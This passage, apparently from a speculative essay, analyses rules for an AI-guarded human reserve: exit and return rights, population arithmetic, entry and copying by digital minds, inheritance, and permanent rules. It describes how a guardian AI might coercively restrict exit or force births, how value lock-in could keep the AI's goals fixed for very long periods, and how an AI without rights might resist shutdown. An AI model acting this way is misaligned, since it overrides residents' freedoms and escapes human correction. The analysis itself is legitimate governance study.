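Someone who leaves the Amish gains a car, more schooling and a wider choice of work, but probably not a longer life. Anderson puts Amish life expectancy at 81.2 years, a few years above the American average. Someone who left a kibbutz gained a better salary. Neither community has faced a choice like the uncle's. He might be choosing between forty more years and several thousand or, if Olson is right that people are animals who die with their bodies, between forty more years and none.

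The 85 per cent figure is a poor forecast for a reserve. It comes from people who believe that God wants them to stay, and for whom leaving would mean giving up their families for a modest material gain. A reserve's residents need not share any religion. The kibbutz may be a better guide. Stanford Magazine reports that people born there had less ideological zeal than the founders, and that practical considerations then counted for more. If skilled workers left the kibbutz for higher wages, some residents of a reserve would surely leave for a cure or an extra thousand years of life.

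Other factors might lead fewer people to leave. Anderson notes that people who leave the Amish tend to stay close to Amish populations, so they have not moved to another world. An upload might never be able to return, and a resident who was unsure of surviving the procedure might put it off for life.

Age would probably matter too. Kibbutz members who left were mostly between 20 and 40, when people have more working years left to benefit from a new career. But a destructive upload risks the rest of a person's biological life, and an eighty-year-old has far less of that to lose than a twenty-year-old.

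### What people say about implants and uploading

The most detailed survey of American views on enhancement dates from November 2021, when the Pew Research Center questioned 10,260 adults. Pew published the results in March 2022. When asked about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately, 13 per cent thought widespread use would be good for society, 56 per cent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. About 20 per cent would want such a chip themselves, and 78 per cent would not. People were more open to editing a baby's genes to greatly reduce the risk of serious disease, which 48 per cent would want for their own baby and 49 per cent would not.

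If a reserve expelled everyone with a chip, and a fifth of each generation got one, it would retain 80 per cent of each generation before anyone left for another reason. The gene-editing answers would matter even more to a reserve that excluded edited children, because almost half the adults said they would want gene editing for their own baby. But the respondents were Americans who did not risk losing a place in a reserve. The founders' descendants might feel differently, as might people outside the United States.

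The psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues have run several studies on mind uploading. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four of them, with 952 participants in all. In the pilot, 268 Americans read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron's function to a computer. His body then falls to the floor, and he wakes up inside the computer.

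People who knew a lot of science fiction approved more of what the scientist did, and people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters or who valued purity condemned it more. Those who feared death tended to approve. Those who condemned suicide also tended to approve, which suggests that they did not think of the scientist as killing himself. Approval was about the same whether he woke up in a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and whether or not his old body died.

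Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, gave a similar story to 1,007 native English speakers recruited online. Participants rated nine statements, such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct way", from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.58 among people who thought the soul or conscious personality ends with the body, 4.21 among the undecided, and 3.91 among believers in some kind of afterlife. All three averages are near the middle of the scale, so people were divided or lukewarm rather than horrified.

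People who felt strongly that their own lives mattered also approved less of uploading, whatever they believed about death. The correlation was only −0.19, so the feeling accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in approval. This is weak support for a guardian who hopes to keep residents by giving them meaningful lives. The sample was also unusual in that about two-thirds were atheists or agnostics. Participants judged a fictional man in a story where the procedure had worked, and none said whether they would upload their own minds.

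Whether people think an upload is the same person is a separate question, and philosophers have tested similar cases. Sergey Blok, George Newman and Lance Rips asked people about an accountant whose brain surgeons had moved into a robot body. People were more likely to say the robot was still the accountant if his memories had survived. That supports the memory theory over Olson's, at least as a description of what ordinary people believe, but the accountant kept his brain and an upload would not. Sara Weaver and John Turri found in 2018 that people readily judged one person to be in two places at once. Residents who thought this way might accept a copy outside as the uncle while he still sat in the kitchen, and see no reason for him to want to leave too.

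What people say about a technology they cannot yet have is a poor guide to what they will do. Before there was a genetic test for Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder, most people at risk said in several surveys that they would take one. Once clinics offered it, fewer than a quarter did in most countries. Opinion can also become more favourable. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought that making test-tube babies was against God's will. In August 1978, weeks after the first one was born healthy, 60 per cent told Gallup they were in favour. A founder who had designed a reserve around the earlier answers would have overestimated demand for the genetic test and underestimated support for test-tube babies.

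### The arithmetic of a population

Retention is only half of what keeps a community going. If each woman has *c* children on average and a share *r* of them stay, then

next generation = this generation × (*c* ÷ 2.1) × *r*.

With modern medicine, a population needs 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. The number is slightly more than two because a few more boys than girls are born and some girls die before having children.

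With 6 children per woman and 85 per cent retention, each generation is 2.4 times the size of the last. These are roughly the Amish figures; Anderson found 6.1 children per woman. If generations are 29 years apart, the population should double about every 23 years. The formula fits well, since Elizabethtown College's estimates of the Amish population grew by 32 per cent between 2017 and 2026, a rate that doubles the population in about 22 years. Converts add little to this growth, since Anderson found only 154 in the past seventy or eighty years.

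Anderson gives the American average as 1.5 children per woman. At that rate and the same retention, each generation would be 61 per cent the size of the one before. If a reserve started with a million people, the fifth generation after the founders would number about 82,000.

| Children per woman | Retention | Next generation | After five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 243% | 84 times the first |
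| 6 | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.1 | 85% | 85% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 71% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 85% | 61% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 36% | 0.6% |

To keep its size, a community needs a retention rate of 2.1 divided by the number of children per woman. With six children per woman, that is 35 per cent, so the Amish could lose almost two-thirds of every generation and not shrink. With 1.5 children, it is 140 per cent, which is impossible. Below 2.1 children per woman, a reserve shrinks even if nobody leaves, and a membership rule that excludes the children of mixed couples would make it shrink faster.

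Differences between groups add up in the same way. Amish America's *6 Things You Probably Didn’t Know About Ohio’s Largest Amish Community* reports how many children women in three groups had, from a sample of households in the 2025 directory for Holmes County, Ohio. Combined with Hickey's retention figures for 2005, they give these results:

| Group | Children per woman | Retention | Next generation |
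|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Weaver | 7.8 | 97% | 3.6 times |
| Old Order | 6.1 | 86% | 2.5 times |
| New Order | 5.8 | 60% | 1.7 times |

If the three groups started out equal in size, the Andy Weaver Amish would make up about 70 per cent of the total after three generations and the New Order about 7 per cent. The formula overstates the New Order's growth, though. *Amish Population Pyramids*, which used the 2010 directory, found that the New Order population was stationary while the other two were expanding. Figures for women who have finished having children reflect family sizes from some years ago, and younger couples may be having fewer children. Families may also have moved away. Still, the formula is probably right about the direction of change. Among several human reserves, the ones with large families and few departures would come to hold most of the people, whether or not their residents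 were the happiest.

The formula also assumes that people who leave do so before they have children. Suppose instead that everyone in a reserve raised a family there and uploaded at eighty. Long-run retention, as usually measured, would be very low, yet the next generation would be as large as if those people had stayed and died at eighty. A departure at twenty reduces the population far more than one at eighty, so a guardian that cared about population size would have the most reason to obstruct young people who want to leave.

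If medicine ended ageing and hardly anyone died, the population would no longer depend on births and could fall only through departures and accidents. If 1 per cent of residents left each year and nobody was born, half would be gone in 69 years.

### A guardian with a number to protect

Founders would naturally tell a guardian to preserve the human population, since that is the reserve's purpose. If women had an average of 1.5 children and 85 per cent of people stayed, the guardian would be failing from the first generation. It would have three ways to do better.

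A guardian could restrict exit. Closing the gates completely would raise the next generation from 61 to 71 per cent of the present one, which would slow the decline but not stop it. Human governments have restricted exit with less at stake. About three million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and skilled, and the government then built the Berlin Wall. A guardian could restrict exit without a wall by putting the reserve's wealth into things nobody can carry, letting schools neglect the skills people need outside, or discouraging the first sibling in each family from going.

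The guardian could raise births. With 85 per cent retention, the reserve would need about 2.5 children per woman, a level that many countries have fallen below and few have returned to. Romania tried to force births up in 1966 by banning most abortions. The birth rate nearly doubled within a year, then fell again as people found ways to evade the law, and many women died after illegal abortions. Nobody would be able to evade a ban that the guardian enforced. The guardian might also grow embryos in artificial wombs and bring up the children itself, which would meet its target without requiring anything of the residents.

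Or it could admit newcomers. A reserve with a million people in each generation would need about 390,000 newcomers per generation to replace those it lost. If most humans outside had changed themselves or uploaded, the guardian could find enough only by loosening the definition of "unenhanced human" it was built to enforce.

Founders could avoid giving the guardian these motives by telling it to keep the territory open to any human who wants to live there, however few do. They would have to accept that the reserve might one day be empty. Many would want a minimum, say a thousand people, so that humanity did not die out. If 61 per cent stayed in each generation, a reserve that began with a million people would reach that minimum after 14 generations, or about four hundred years. The guardian would then have the old reason to keep the remaining thousand from leaving.

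## Return, entry by digital minds, and inheritance

Retention figures count everyone who leaves as gone for good, but some leavers will want to come back, as the aunt in the invented family does. Whether she can return also matters to people who have never left, because leaving is less risky if they can undo it.

### A person's own country

International law protects the right to return more strongly than the right to leave. Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict departures when necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. Human Rights Watch notes that these exceptions do not apply to return. Article 12(4) forbids states to deprive anyone "arbitrarily" of the right to enter "his own country". The founders of a reserve would probably prefer the opposite, letting people leave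 freely but restricting who may enter.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which ruled on Sandra Lovelace's case, explained both phrases in *General Comment No. 27* (1999). A person's own country can be any country to which they have such special ties that they "cannot be considered to be a mere alien", even if they are not a national of it. The committee's examples include people whose government has illegally stripped them of their nationality. The right may also cover someone born abroad who has never visited the country. Refusing entry can be arbitrary even if a law provides for it, and the committee saw few circumstances, if any, in which keeping people out of their own country could be reasonable.

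Stefan Nystrom was born in Sweden while his mother was visiting relatives, arrived in Australia when he was 25 days old, and grew up thinking he was Australian. The government cancelled his visa because of his criminal record and deported him to Sweden. Melbourne Law School's *Nystrom v Australia* summarises the committee's 2011 decision that Australia was his own country and had to let him back. Some members dissented because they feared the decision would give many foreigners a second nationality in practice and weaken the protection of actual nationals. The vote on this point was ten to five, and Australia refused to comply, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Government defies UN directive to return deported man to Australia*.

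John Falzon moved from Malta to Australia at age three and lived there for more than sixty years without applying for citizenship. Australia deported him in 2018, after he served a prison sentence for trafficking cannabis. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2024) considered how long he had lived in Australia, his family there, whether he had meant to stay, and whether he had such ties elsewhere. The committee ruled for him, with four of its seventeen members dissenting. It accepted that Australia wanted to protect the public, but Australia had not explained whether it had considered anything less drastic than deportation.

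The aunt grew up in the reserve and her family lives there, which helps her case. But she once meant to leave for good, and she may have friends and work outside. Her old intention should not count for much, since nobody can use a right to return without first leaving. The committee's point about less drastic measures would help her most, because a guardian that feared her copies would have to consider forbidding her to copy herself before it turned her away.

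The committee also warned states not to block someone's return by taking away their nationality first. If uploading automatically ended the aunt's membership, the guardian would treat her roughly as the Indian Act treated Sandra Lovelace. But the covenant binds states, and no court could enforce it against a guardian, so the founders would have to write a similar right into the guardian's rules.

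### The aunt's body, skills and memories

All this assumes that the aunt is the person who left. If Eric Olson is right that people are animals, the woman who left is dead and the mind asking to enter began its life outside. That mind might still have a claim, because the committee allowed for people who come to their own country for the first time. A mind that remembers a childhood in the reserve and loves people there is at least as close to the place as a child born to emigrants. The guardian could therefore admit the mind without first settling whether the aunt survived.

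If an aunt who left the reserve has made nine copies of herself, the reserve would have to decide how many to admit. They all remember the same house and have the same relatives. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights collectively, such as rights in shared intellectual property. The right to return could work the same way. One person left, so one may come back, and the copies can decide among themselves which one. This avoids arguments over which copy is the real aunt and ensures that the reserve never takes back more people than it lost.

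Founders might insist that the aunt return in a biological body, which would make her no easier to copy than her neighbours. Technicians would have to grow a brain and arrange its connections to match her program. That may be harder than uploading, which only requires reading a brain. Until someone learned to do it, the requirement would amount to a ban on return. Even then, the aunt would face the uncle's problem in reverse, because some theories imply that she would die in the transfer.

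Shulman and Bostrom defend a principle that counts against such a requirement: a mind in a computer has the same moral status as a mind in a brain if both work the same way and have the same experiences. They add that equal status does not always mean identical treatment, and that minds that are easy to copy may need their own rules on reproduction. On this view, the guardian could forbid the aunt from copying herself but would need a further reason to demand living neurons. It might be enough to require that her only running copy be in a robot body.

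Her added abilities are a smaller obstacle. If she thinks a thousand times faster than a human, the guardian can slow her down while she is inside and restore her speed when she leaves. But ten years outside at that speed would have given her ten thousand years of experience, and her thirty earlier years in the reserve would make up about 0.3 per cent of her life. The guardian could delete her memories of the years outside, and her family would have the woman they remember. If a person continues through memory, that would come close to killing the one who asked to come home. Restarting a scan made the day she left would be no better for her, because she would still be outside while a younger version of her moved in.

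The old scan would be better used to review how the aunt has changed. Bostrom and Shulman propose that an earlier saved state of a digital mind could examine later changes to it and approve or veto them. The aunt's saved self could spend an afternoon with her and tell the guardian whether she still seemed to be the same woman or somebody outside had rebuilt her to serve their own ends. The guardian would also want to inspect her program, since a good enough forgery might fool even her saved self.

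### Free return, a trial period, or none

A right to return also changes how many people leave. Take the resident from the earlier example, who rates life inside at 60 and would lose 10 by moving. Suppose she thinks life outside is equally likely to be worth 100 or 30 to her. If she cannot come back, leaving is worth 65 on average, minus 10 for the move. That is 55, so she stays. If she can come back, she will stay outside if life there is worth 100 and return to 60 if it is worth 30, which averages 80. Subtracting 10 for the first move and an average of 5 for a possible second one gives 65, which is more than 60, so she leaves.

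If everyone were like her, all residents would stay in a reserve that allowed no return, whereas with free return they would all leave and half would come back. A guardian told to protect the size of the population would therefore have a reason to forbid return, even though residents would be worse off. Free return might partly make up for the losses by bringing back people who would have left anyway and were disappointed, and who can tell their neighbours what the outside is like.

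A trial departure lets people come back within a fixed time, perhaps five years. Åland, a self-governing Swedish-speaking region of Finland, has a similar rule. Its people need a "right of domicile" to vote in regional elections or to own land without a special permit, and they normally lose it after five years of living elsewhere. They may still move back and earn the right again. If a reserve instead stayed closed to anyone who missed the deadline, people would have to make a final choice just as they were settling into a new life. The UN Human Rights Committee would probably object, since it holds that the freedom to leave must not depend on how long someone stays away.

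Deadlines also work badly for uploads. After five years outside, the father would be five years older, but the uploaded uncle could have lived through five thousand years. If the guardian instead limited him to one year of experience, the uncle would have to return within nine hours.

Banning all return is simple and keeps out impostors, but there is little other reason to apply the ban to someone like the father, who would come back as the same unaltered human who left. Founders could let unaltered humans return at any time in their lives and give uploads one place for each person who left, with conditions on copying and speed.

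### Minds that never lived in the reserve

The aunt's claim rests on her past in the reserve, and most digital minds have no past there. Some could still have urgent reasons to ask for a place. Shulman and Bostrom expect that owners of computers may often erase an "obsolete" mind and replace it with a newer edition. The outside world could then contain enormous numbers of adult minds who die within weeks, though they could have lived for centuries. They would resemble refugees, and helping them would take little energy. In Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical case, the energy that supports one human would support 120 digital minds. A reserve of a million people that gave up 1 per cent of its energy could therefore keep 1.2 million digital minds alive.

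The same figure explains why founders would refuse. After that modest act of charity, humans would be a minority in their own reserve.

Digital minds could become numerous even if few were admitted. If the guardian admitted one, and it and its copies each made another copy every day, there would be more than a million of them after twenty days (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The Amish, one of the fastest-growing human populations, double in about 23 years and would need 460 years for the same growth. A reserve with few computers would run out of them long before there were a million copies, but the newcomers would have a reason to build more. A human minority can often see a change in population coming for decades and respond to it, but here the newcomers could choose when it happened.

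Recent work on AI rights bears only indirectly on this dispute. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish natural persons, whose basic rights governments must recognise, from corporations, which governments create and may dissolve. They do not think that current language models qualify as natural persons. They argue that American law would permit a compulsory off-switch even for a future AI that did qualify, as long as the switch suspended the system and saved its state instead of deleting it. They compare this with quarantine and pre-trial detention. Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Noah Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have opposed AI rights because they fear that such rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system.

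Alexander and Simon reply that an AI with rights might cooperate with a shutdown that an AI without rights would resist. If they are right, a reserve could admit digital minds and suspend any that became dangerous. But they combine shutdown with due process and regular safety reviews, which a trusted AI system might carry out. If nobody could overrule the reserve's guardian, it could ignore any reviewer, and a digital resident would have less protection than Alexander and Simon intend.

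Recognising digital minds as persons would not settle whether they may enter a reserve, since countries already turn away foreigners, who are also persons. The committee accepts that a state may limit people's freedom to settle in areas where indigenous or minority communities live, and biological humans might be such a minority by the time anyone built a reserve. Protecting a minority is a better argument for a closed border than any claim that humans matter more, but it does little to justify sending a mind back to someone who intends to erase it.

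### Visits, bodies, copies and votes

Some rules fall between open entry and exclusion. To judge whether such a rule is fair, Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether people would accept it for humans who had the same powers as digital minds. They imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Governments would surely limit births, perhaps by making parents post a bond first or by rationing permits. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would need rules to stop the richest candidate from winning elections by buying the most duplicates.

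Visits pass this test easily, since countries already admit human visitors who may not settle. The aunt could come for her niece's birthday by controlling a robot body while her program ran on a computer outside the reserve. The guardian could end the visit without harming her by cutting the connection. If her computer were on the Moon, though, each exchange would take at least 2.6 seconds, which would feel like 43 minutes to a mind running at a thousand times human speed. She would need to slow herself down to hold a conversation.

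A rule of one body per mind is meant to make digital residents as easy to count as humans. It fails if a body's computer can run more than one mind. The guardian would have to inspect the computer to check, and if it can do that, it could count the minds directly. The rule still helps human neighbours know whom they are talking to.

Banning copies inside the reserve deals with the twenty-day problem but needs an exception for backups. Without one, a digital resident whose body burned in a fire would die even though a saved copy could have prevented it. The guardian could allow a stored copy as long as only one copy ran at a time. It should also set entry quotas by lineage, meaning a mind together with all its copies, because a mind could make a million copies outside and every one of them could apply for entry.

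Residence without a vote keeps humans in control of whatever the guardian lets residents decide. It doesn't limit demand for land or energy, since voteless residents use both like anyone else. It could also create the kind of subordinate caste that Bostrom and Shulman want their principles to prevent. Shulman and Bostrom mention a milder possibility, in which a mind that copies itself shares a single vote with its copies. A mind with eight copies would then have a ninth of a vote, as would each copy, and making more copies would gain it no extra voting power. The reserve could divide a single energy ration among them in the same way.

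Under these limits, a digital resident could not outnumber the humans by copying itself. Founders might still object that a single superintelligent newcomer could dominate the reserve, or that they wanted to live only among humans. The first objection would not apply to the aunt running at human speed, but the second would apply however she behaved. Her relatives might reasonably ask why their neighbours' wish for human company should outweigh their own wish to have her with them.

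### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have considered whether an AI can be a legal person. Idaho's law on the question has been in force since July 2022, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, and North Dakota and Utah followed in 2023 and 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or passed such measures by late June.

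| State | Latest status found |
|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Enacted in 2024 |
| Tennessee | Passed by the legislature by 20 April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed by the House, 94 to 2, in March 2026; favourable report by 20 April |
| Ohio, South Carolina, Washington, Missouri | Pending in late June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Announced in September 2026 |

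The April entries come from JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The Regulatory Review still listed Tennessee's bill as pending two months later, so it may not have become law by then.

Sponsors of bills against AI personhood have practical and moral motives. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", and mentioned people who try to marry AI companions. Pluribus News' *States want to clarify* reports that Thad Claggett introduced a bill in Ohio in 2025 that declares AI systems "nonsentient". Adrielle Camuel's bill in Kentucky would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). That aim makes sense whatever AI turns out to be, because a company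 should not escape responsibility by blaming its software. Declaring by statute that no AI is sentient is harder to defend. The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature, and notes that the AI company Anthropic describes its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain".

The Ohio bill would bar AI systems from owning property or being anyone's spouse. Laws like this would not keep digital minds out of a reserve, because residents could bring them in as property, much as Moravec's robots live on Earth as servants. The laws might have more effect on people who upload. A court would have to decide whether a law about artificial intelligence covers a mind copied from a human brain. If the court decided that it does, a married man who owned a house would lose his marriage and the house by uploading.

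### Whether uploading opens an estate

When someone dies, an executor or administrator collects the estate, pays the debts and passes on the rest. If the guardian treated uploading as a death, the niece would inherit the uncle's share of the house at once, but if it treated uploading as a move, she might never inherit it.

The law has sometimes let heirs inherit from living people. In medieval England, a monk was legally dead from the day he took his vows, and his heirs inherited at once, although he might live another fifty years. Courts today can declare a missing person dead, and many legal systems have rules for what happens to the property if that person returns. So a guardian could choose an inheritance rule without first deciding whether the uncle survives.

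The uncle could decide most of this himself by giving property away before the scan or naming the upload in his will. For people who make no plans, the guardian could give land in the reserve to heirs who live there and money to the upload. The uncle's niece would then get the house whether or not he survives uploading. If he does survive, he would have money to live on outside the reserve, but if he dies, his savings would go to a mind that is not him. If the scan leaves him alive, no one should inherit from him, and the upload would own only what he gave it.

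### Eight copies of one heir

Copies complicate inheritance from other people. Suppose a parent dies without a will, leaving three children, one of whom has uploaded and runs as eight copies. Each child should get a third, but if every copy counts as a child, there are ten heirs and the copies take eight-tenths of the estate. In general, if one of *n* children exists as *k* copies, the copies' share is *k* ÷ (*k* + *n* − 1). With three children, a hundred copies would take 98 per cent. The other two children could protect their shares only by uploading and copying themselves too, so all three would have a reason to make more copies before the parent died.

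| Rule | All eight copies together | Each copy | Each of the other two children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy is a child | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| The copies share one child's portion | 33.3% | 4.2% | 33.3% |
| Only one copy inherits | 33.3% | 33.3% for one, nothing for seven | 33.3% |
| Uploading counts as death, and copies are not heirs | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The second rule is the best of these, and it has a long history. In many legal systems, if a child dies before a parent, the dead child's own children divide that child's share, so a large branch of the family takes no more than a small one. If copies are treated as one branch, making more of them reduces each copy's share but not the siblings' shares. Shulman and Bostrom's shared vote follows the same principle. The third rule would also protect the siblings, but somebody would have to choose which copy inherits.

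Parents who didn't think of copies could still get around the rule by accident if they left equal sums to "each of my grandchildren." The guardian could take such words to mean lineages unless the will made a different meaning clear.

### Land that splits and land that never comes back

Sharing one portion protects the siblings, but it can make land useless, as happened on Native American reservations in the United States. From 1887, the government divided much of the tribes' common land into individual plots, called allotments, and held many of them in trust. When an owner died, the heirs usually received shares of the whole plot instead of separate pieces, and their heirs received shares of those shares. If every owner has three heirs, one plot has 243 owners after five generations.

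In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot on the Lake Traverse Reservation that had 439 owners. The land was worth about $8,000 and earned $1,080 a year, while the government spent an estimated $17,560 a year administering it. The owner with the smallest share was due one cent every 177 years. Congress had tried to reduce such splitting by transferring the smallest shares to the tribes when their owners died, but the Court struck that law down because it paid the heirs nothing. The government later spent about $1.7 billion buying shares from willing owners and returning them to tribes.

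Copying could split land this way within days. The simplest protection is to let a lineage own land only as a single owner, with one representative who can lease or sell it. The guardian should adopt that rule before the first upload inherits, because *Hodel v. Irving* suggests that it is hard to take even worthless shares away from people who already own them.

Owners who never die create the opposite problem. English kings faced a version of it with the Church, which kept the land it received and left no heirs for the Crown to tax. In 1279 Edward I banned further transfers of land to religious bodies. Suppose everyone in a reserve owns the same amount of land, and 15 per cent of each generation upload and keep theirs. After five generations, owners outside would hold 56 per cent of the land (1 − 0.85⁵), and residents would be paying rent to them, including some who had left generations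 earlier.

Founders could avoid private estates in land by having the community own everything, as the Hutterites, a Christian group, do. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Hutterite colony in Manitoba had expelled members who joined another church, and they asked for a share of the property they had worked for years to build up. The Supreme Court of Canada refused because they had agreed to rules under which the colony owned the property and nobody who left could claim any of it. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented, objecting that members could change their religion only by giving up everything they had, even the clothes on their backs.

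The majority reasoned that if every leaver could take a share, a few departures might force a colony to sell the farm that supported everybody else. Founders of a reserve could make the same argument. But the Hutterites had signed the rules as adults, and Canada offered them jobs and welfare outside the colony. Someone born in a reserve would not have agreed to its rules and would have no jobs or welfare outside, so under the same rule they could leave only with nothing to live on.

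### What a ban on land sales costs people who leave

Tegmark's human-only zones allow private ownership but forbid sales to non-humans. The allotment of Native American reservations shows why such a ban might be necessary. Between 1887 and 1934, the land in Native American hands fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million. The government sold much of the lost land to settlers as "surplus". Once the restrictions on sale ended, many owners also sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Each sale may have made sense to a family that needed the money, but the tribe could not reassemble its reservation afterwards.

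A ban on selling houses to digital buyers shifts part of the cost of keeping the territory onto those who leave. Suppose a house is worth 20 to another resident and 100 to a digital company that wants the site. An owner who leaves loses 80 because of the ban. The reserve could compensate leavers from taxes. If 15 of every 100 residents left in each generation, and the treasury bought their houses for 100 and resold them to residents for 20, it would lose 1,200. Each of the 85 who stayed would have to pay about 14, or most of what their own house would sell for within the reserve. If the treasury paid leavers only 20, it would lose nothing as long as it could resell the houses at that price, but it might struggle to find buyers if the reserve's population were shrinking.

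So the reserve could promise leavers the price a resident would pay, but probably not the price an outsider would. That promise is worth more to an upload than to someone who leaves in a human body. If the uncle's house sold for ten years of a human's living costs, then by Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical figures, the money would keep him running as an upload for 1,200 years. The same sum would last the father ten years, or less if food and air cost more outside. Moravec's severance pay goes to people who give up their humanity, but the father might need it more.

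The aunt could inherit on the same terms. If her parents left her the house, the treasury would buy it at the resident's price and send her the money, which she would be entitled to whether or not the guardian let her come home.

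## The risks of fixing the rules permanently

Founders who settled all these questions would get some of the answers wrong. Human lawmakers also make mistakes, but the laws containing them seldom last. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and found that about half had ended within 19 years. A guardian AI could keep a rule in force for much longer.

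### How a rule could outlast its authors

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift because the people who run them die and their successors understand the job differently. A computer can store exact copies of a mind that understands the job, and comparing the copies can reveal any damage so that it can be repaired.

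Suppose a guardian keeps 11 copies of its founding values in different places, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong in any year. Once a year, the guardian compares the copies and overwrites any that disagree with the majority. It can lose the original values only if at least six copies go wrong in the same year. If the faults are independent, the chance of that in any year is about 462 × 0.001⁶, or one in two thousand trillion. The calculation does not cover sabotage, because a saboteur would attack all 11 copies at once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore think that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could interrupt such an institution.

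The philosopher William MacAskill turns their argument into a procedure in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). The founders build an AI that understands their constitution and whose goal is to enforce it. They give it control of the police and the army, and it watches for anyone building machines loyal to something else. Because the AI keeps learning, its understanding of the constitution could shift, so from time to time it restarts its original version to check its current interpretation. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of arguing over what they meant.

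A reserve's rules could become permanent despite the turbulence of history. MacAskill points out that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles. Regimes have fallen because rulers died, children rejected their parents' values, inventions upset the balance of power, or rivals invaded. In a reserve, medicine might end ageing, and the guardian could influence children and forbid inventions. The guardian would still have powerful neighbours as rivals, but a LessWrong post, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, suggests that even they could be stable. If AIs start out caring slightly about humanity and can prevent their own values from drifting, that concern could last indefinitely.

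### Why founders might forbid amendments

If residents can move the boundary, minds outside can try to get them to move it. Those minds would be patient and persuasive, and might be rich enough to offer every resident a thousand extra years of life in return for a yes vote. They would need to succeed only once, because a reserve full of newcomers would be very unlikely to vote to expel them. If they had one chance in a thousand of succeeding each year, they would have a 63 per cent chance within 1,000 years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 99 per cent within 5,000.

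Founders would have to weigh this danger against the chance that their own rule was seriously flawed. Suppose that chance is 30 per cent, that residents with the power to amend would correct any flaw, and that a flawed rule is as bad as a captured one. Over 1,000 years, a permanent rule is then safer than an amendable one if the yearly risk that the amendable rule is captured is above about 1 in 2,800. Nobody can estimate either number well, but someone who expects superhuman persuasion from outside has a serious reason to prefer a permanent rule.

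MacAskill points out that a fascist could use the argument for fixing a society's values to protect a fascist regime from liberal democracy, just as a liberal democrat could use it to guard against a later fascist takeover. The argument supports any rule equally well, so it gives founders no reason to think theirs deserves to last. KH wants to protect a place for humans, but would still leave humanity free in principle to decide after long reflection that other minds should take over.

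Even with a ban on amendments, outsiders could try to corrupt the guardian, or to influence the founders beforehand. If outsiders shaped the rules while the founders were drafting them, the ban would prevent anyone from undoing that influence.

A permanent membership rule can fail in at least four ways. A case may arise that its drafters did not foresee, or the population may change while the rule stays the same. The guardian may keep the wording but change its meaning. The rule may also harm people outside the reserve who have no say in correcting it.

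### Cases nobody imagined

In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies with DNA from three people. Their mothers had faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and carry a few genes of their own. Embryologists had moved the parents' DNA from each fertilised egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. Suppose a reserve admits children only if both biological parents belong, and the egg donor is enhanced. The rule doesn't settle whether the child belongs, because its drafters assumed that every child has two biological parents.

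Drafters also misjudge what will matter. MacAskill's companion essay, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty, which repeatedly names the Moon but groups everything else beyond Earth as "other celestial bodies". Even within the solar system, those bodies hold vastly more resources than the Moon.

Consulting the guardian's original self would not help much with a new case. That version would know exactly what the founders thought, but the founders had no view on, for example, a child with three biological parents. It would therefore have to make a new decision, and it would know less about the present than any later version of the guardian.

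### A population that outgrows its definition

Almost no adults could digest the sugar in milk until some time in the past 10,000 years. About a third now can, because the genes for digesting it spread among people who kept animals. If founders in 8000 BC had told a guardian to protect only people with typical human genes and digestion, the guardian might by now have expelled a third of the world's adults.

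Most genetic change is less useful, but it never stops. Each baby has about 70 new mutations, roughly 35 in each of its two copies of the genome. After 1,000 years, or about 34 generations, a typical copy would have collected some 1,200 new mutations. The guardian could prevent this only by editing every embryo in every generation back to the founders' pattern, but then every resident would be genetically edited.

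Definitions based on ability or parentage have similar problems. Average ability can rise past a fixed ceiling, and a two-parent rule can shrink a group to nothing. A looser definition avoids expelling people but may not protect what the founders cared about. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* defines humanity's future as everything that grows out of modern civilisation, even if in the distant future that includes no biological humans. A guardian using that definition could judge that humanity was doing well even after the last resident had left the reserve.

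### The same words with a different meaning

Under Isaac Asimov's three laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm, must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. The laws never define a human being. Two of Asimov's stories can serve as thought experiments about what a guardian might do without that definition.

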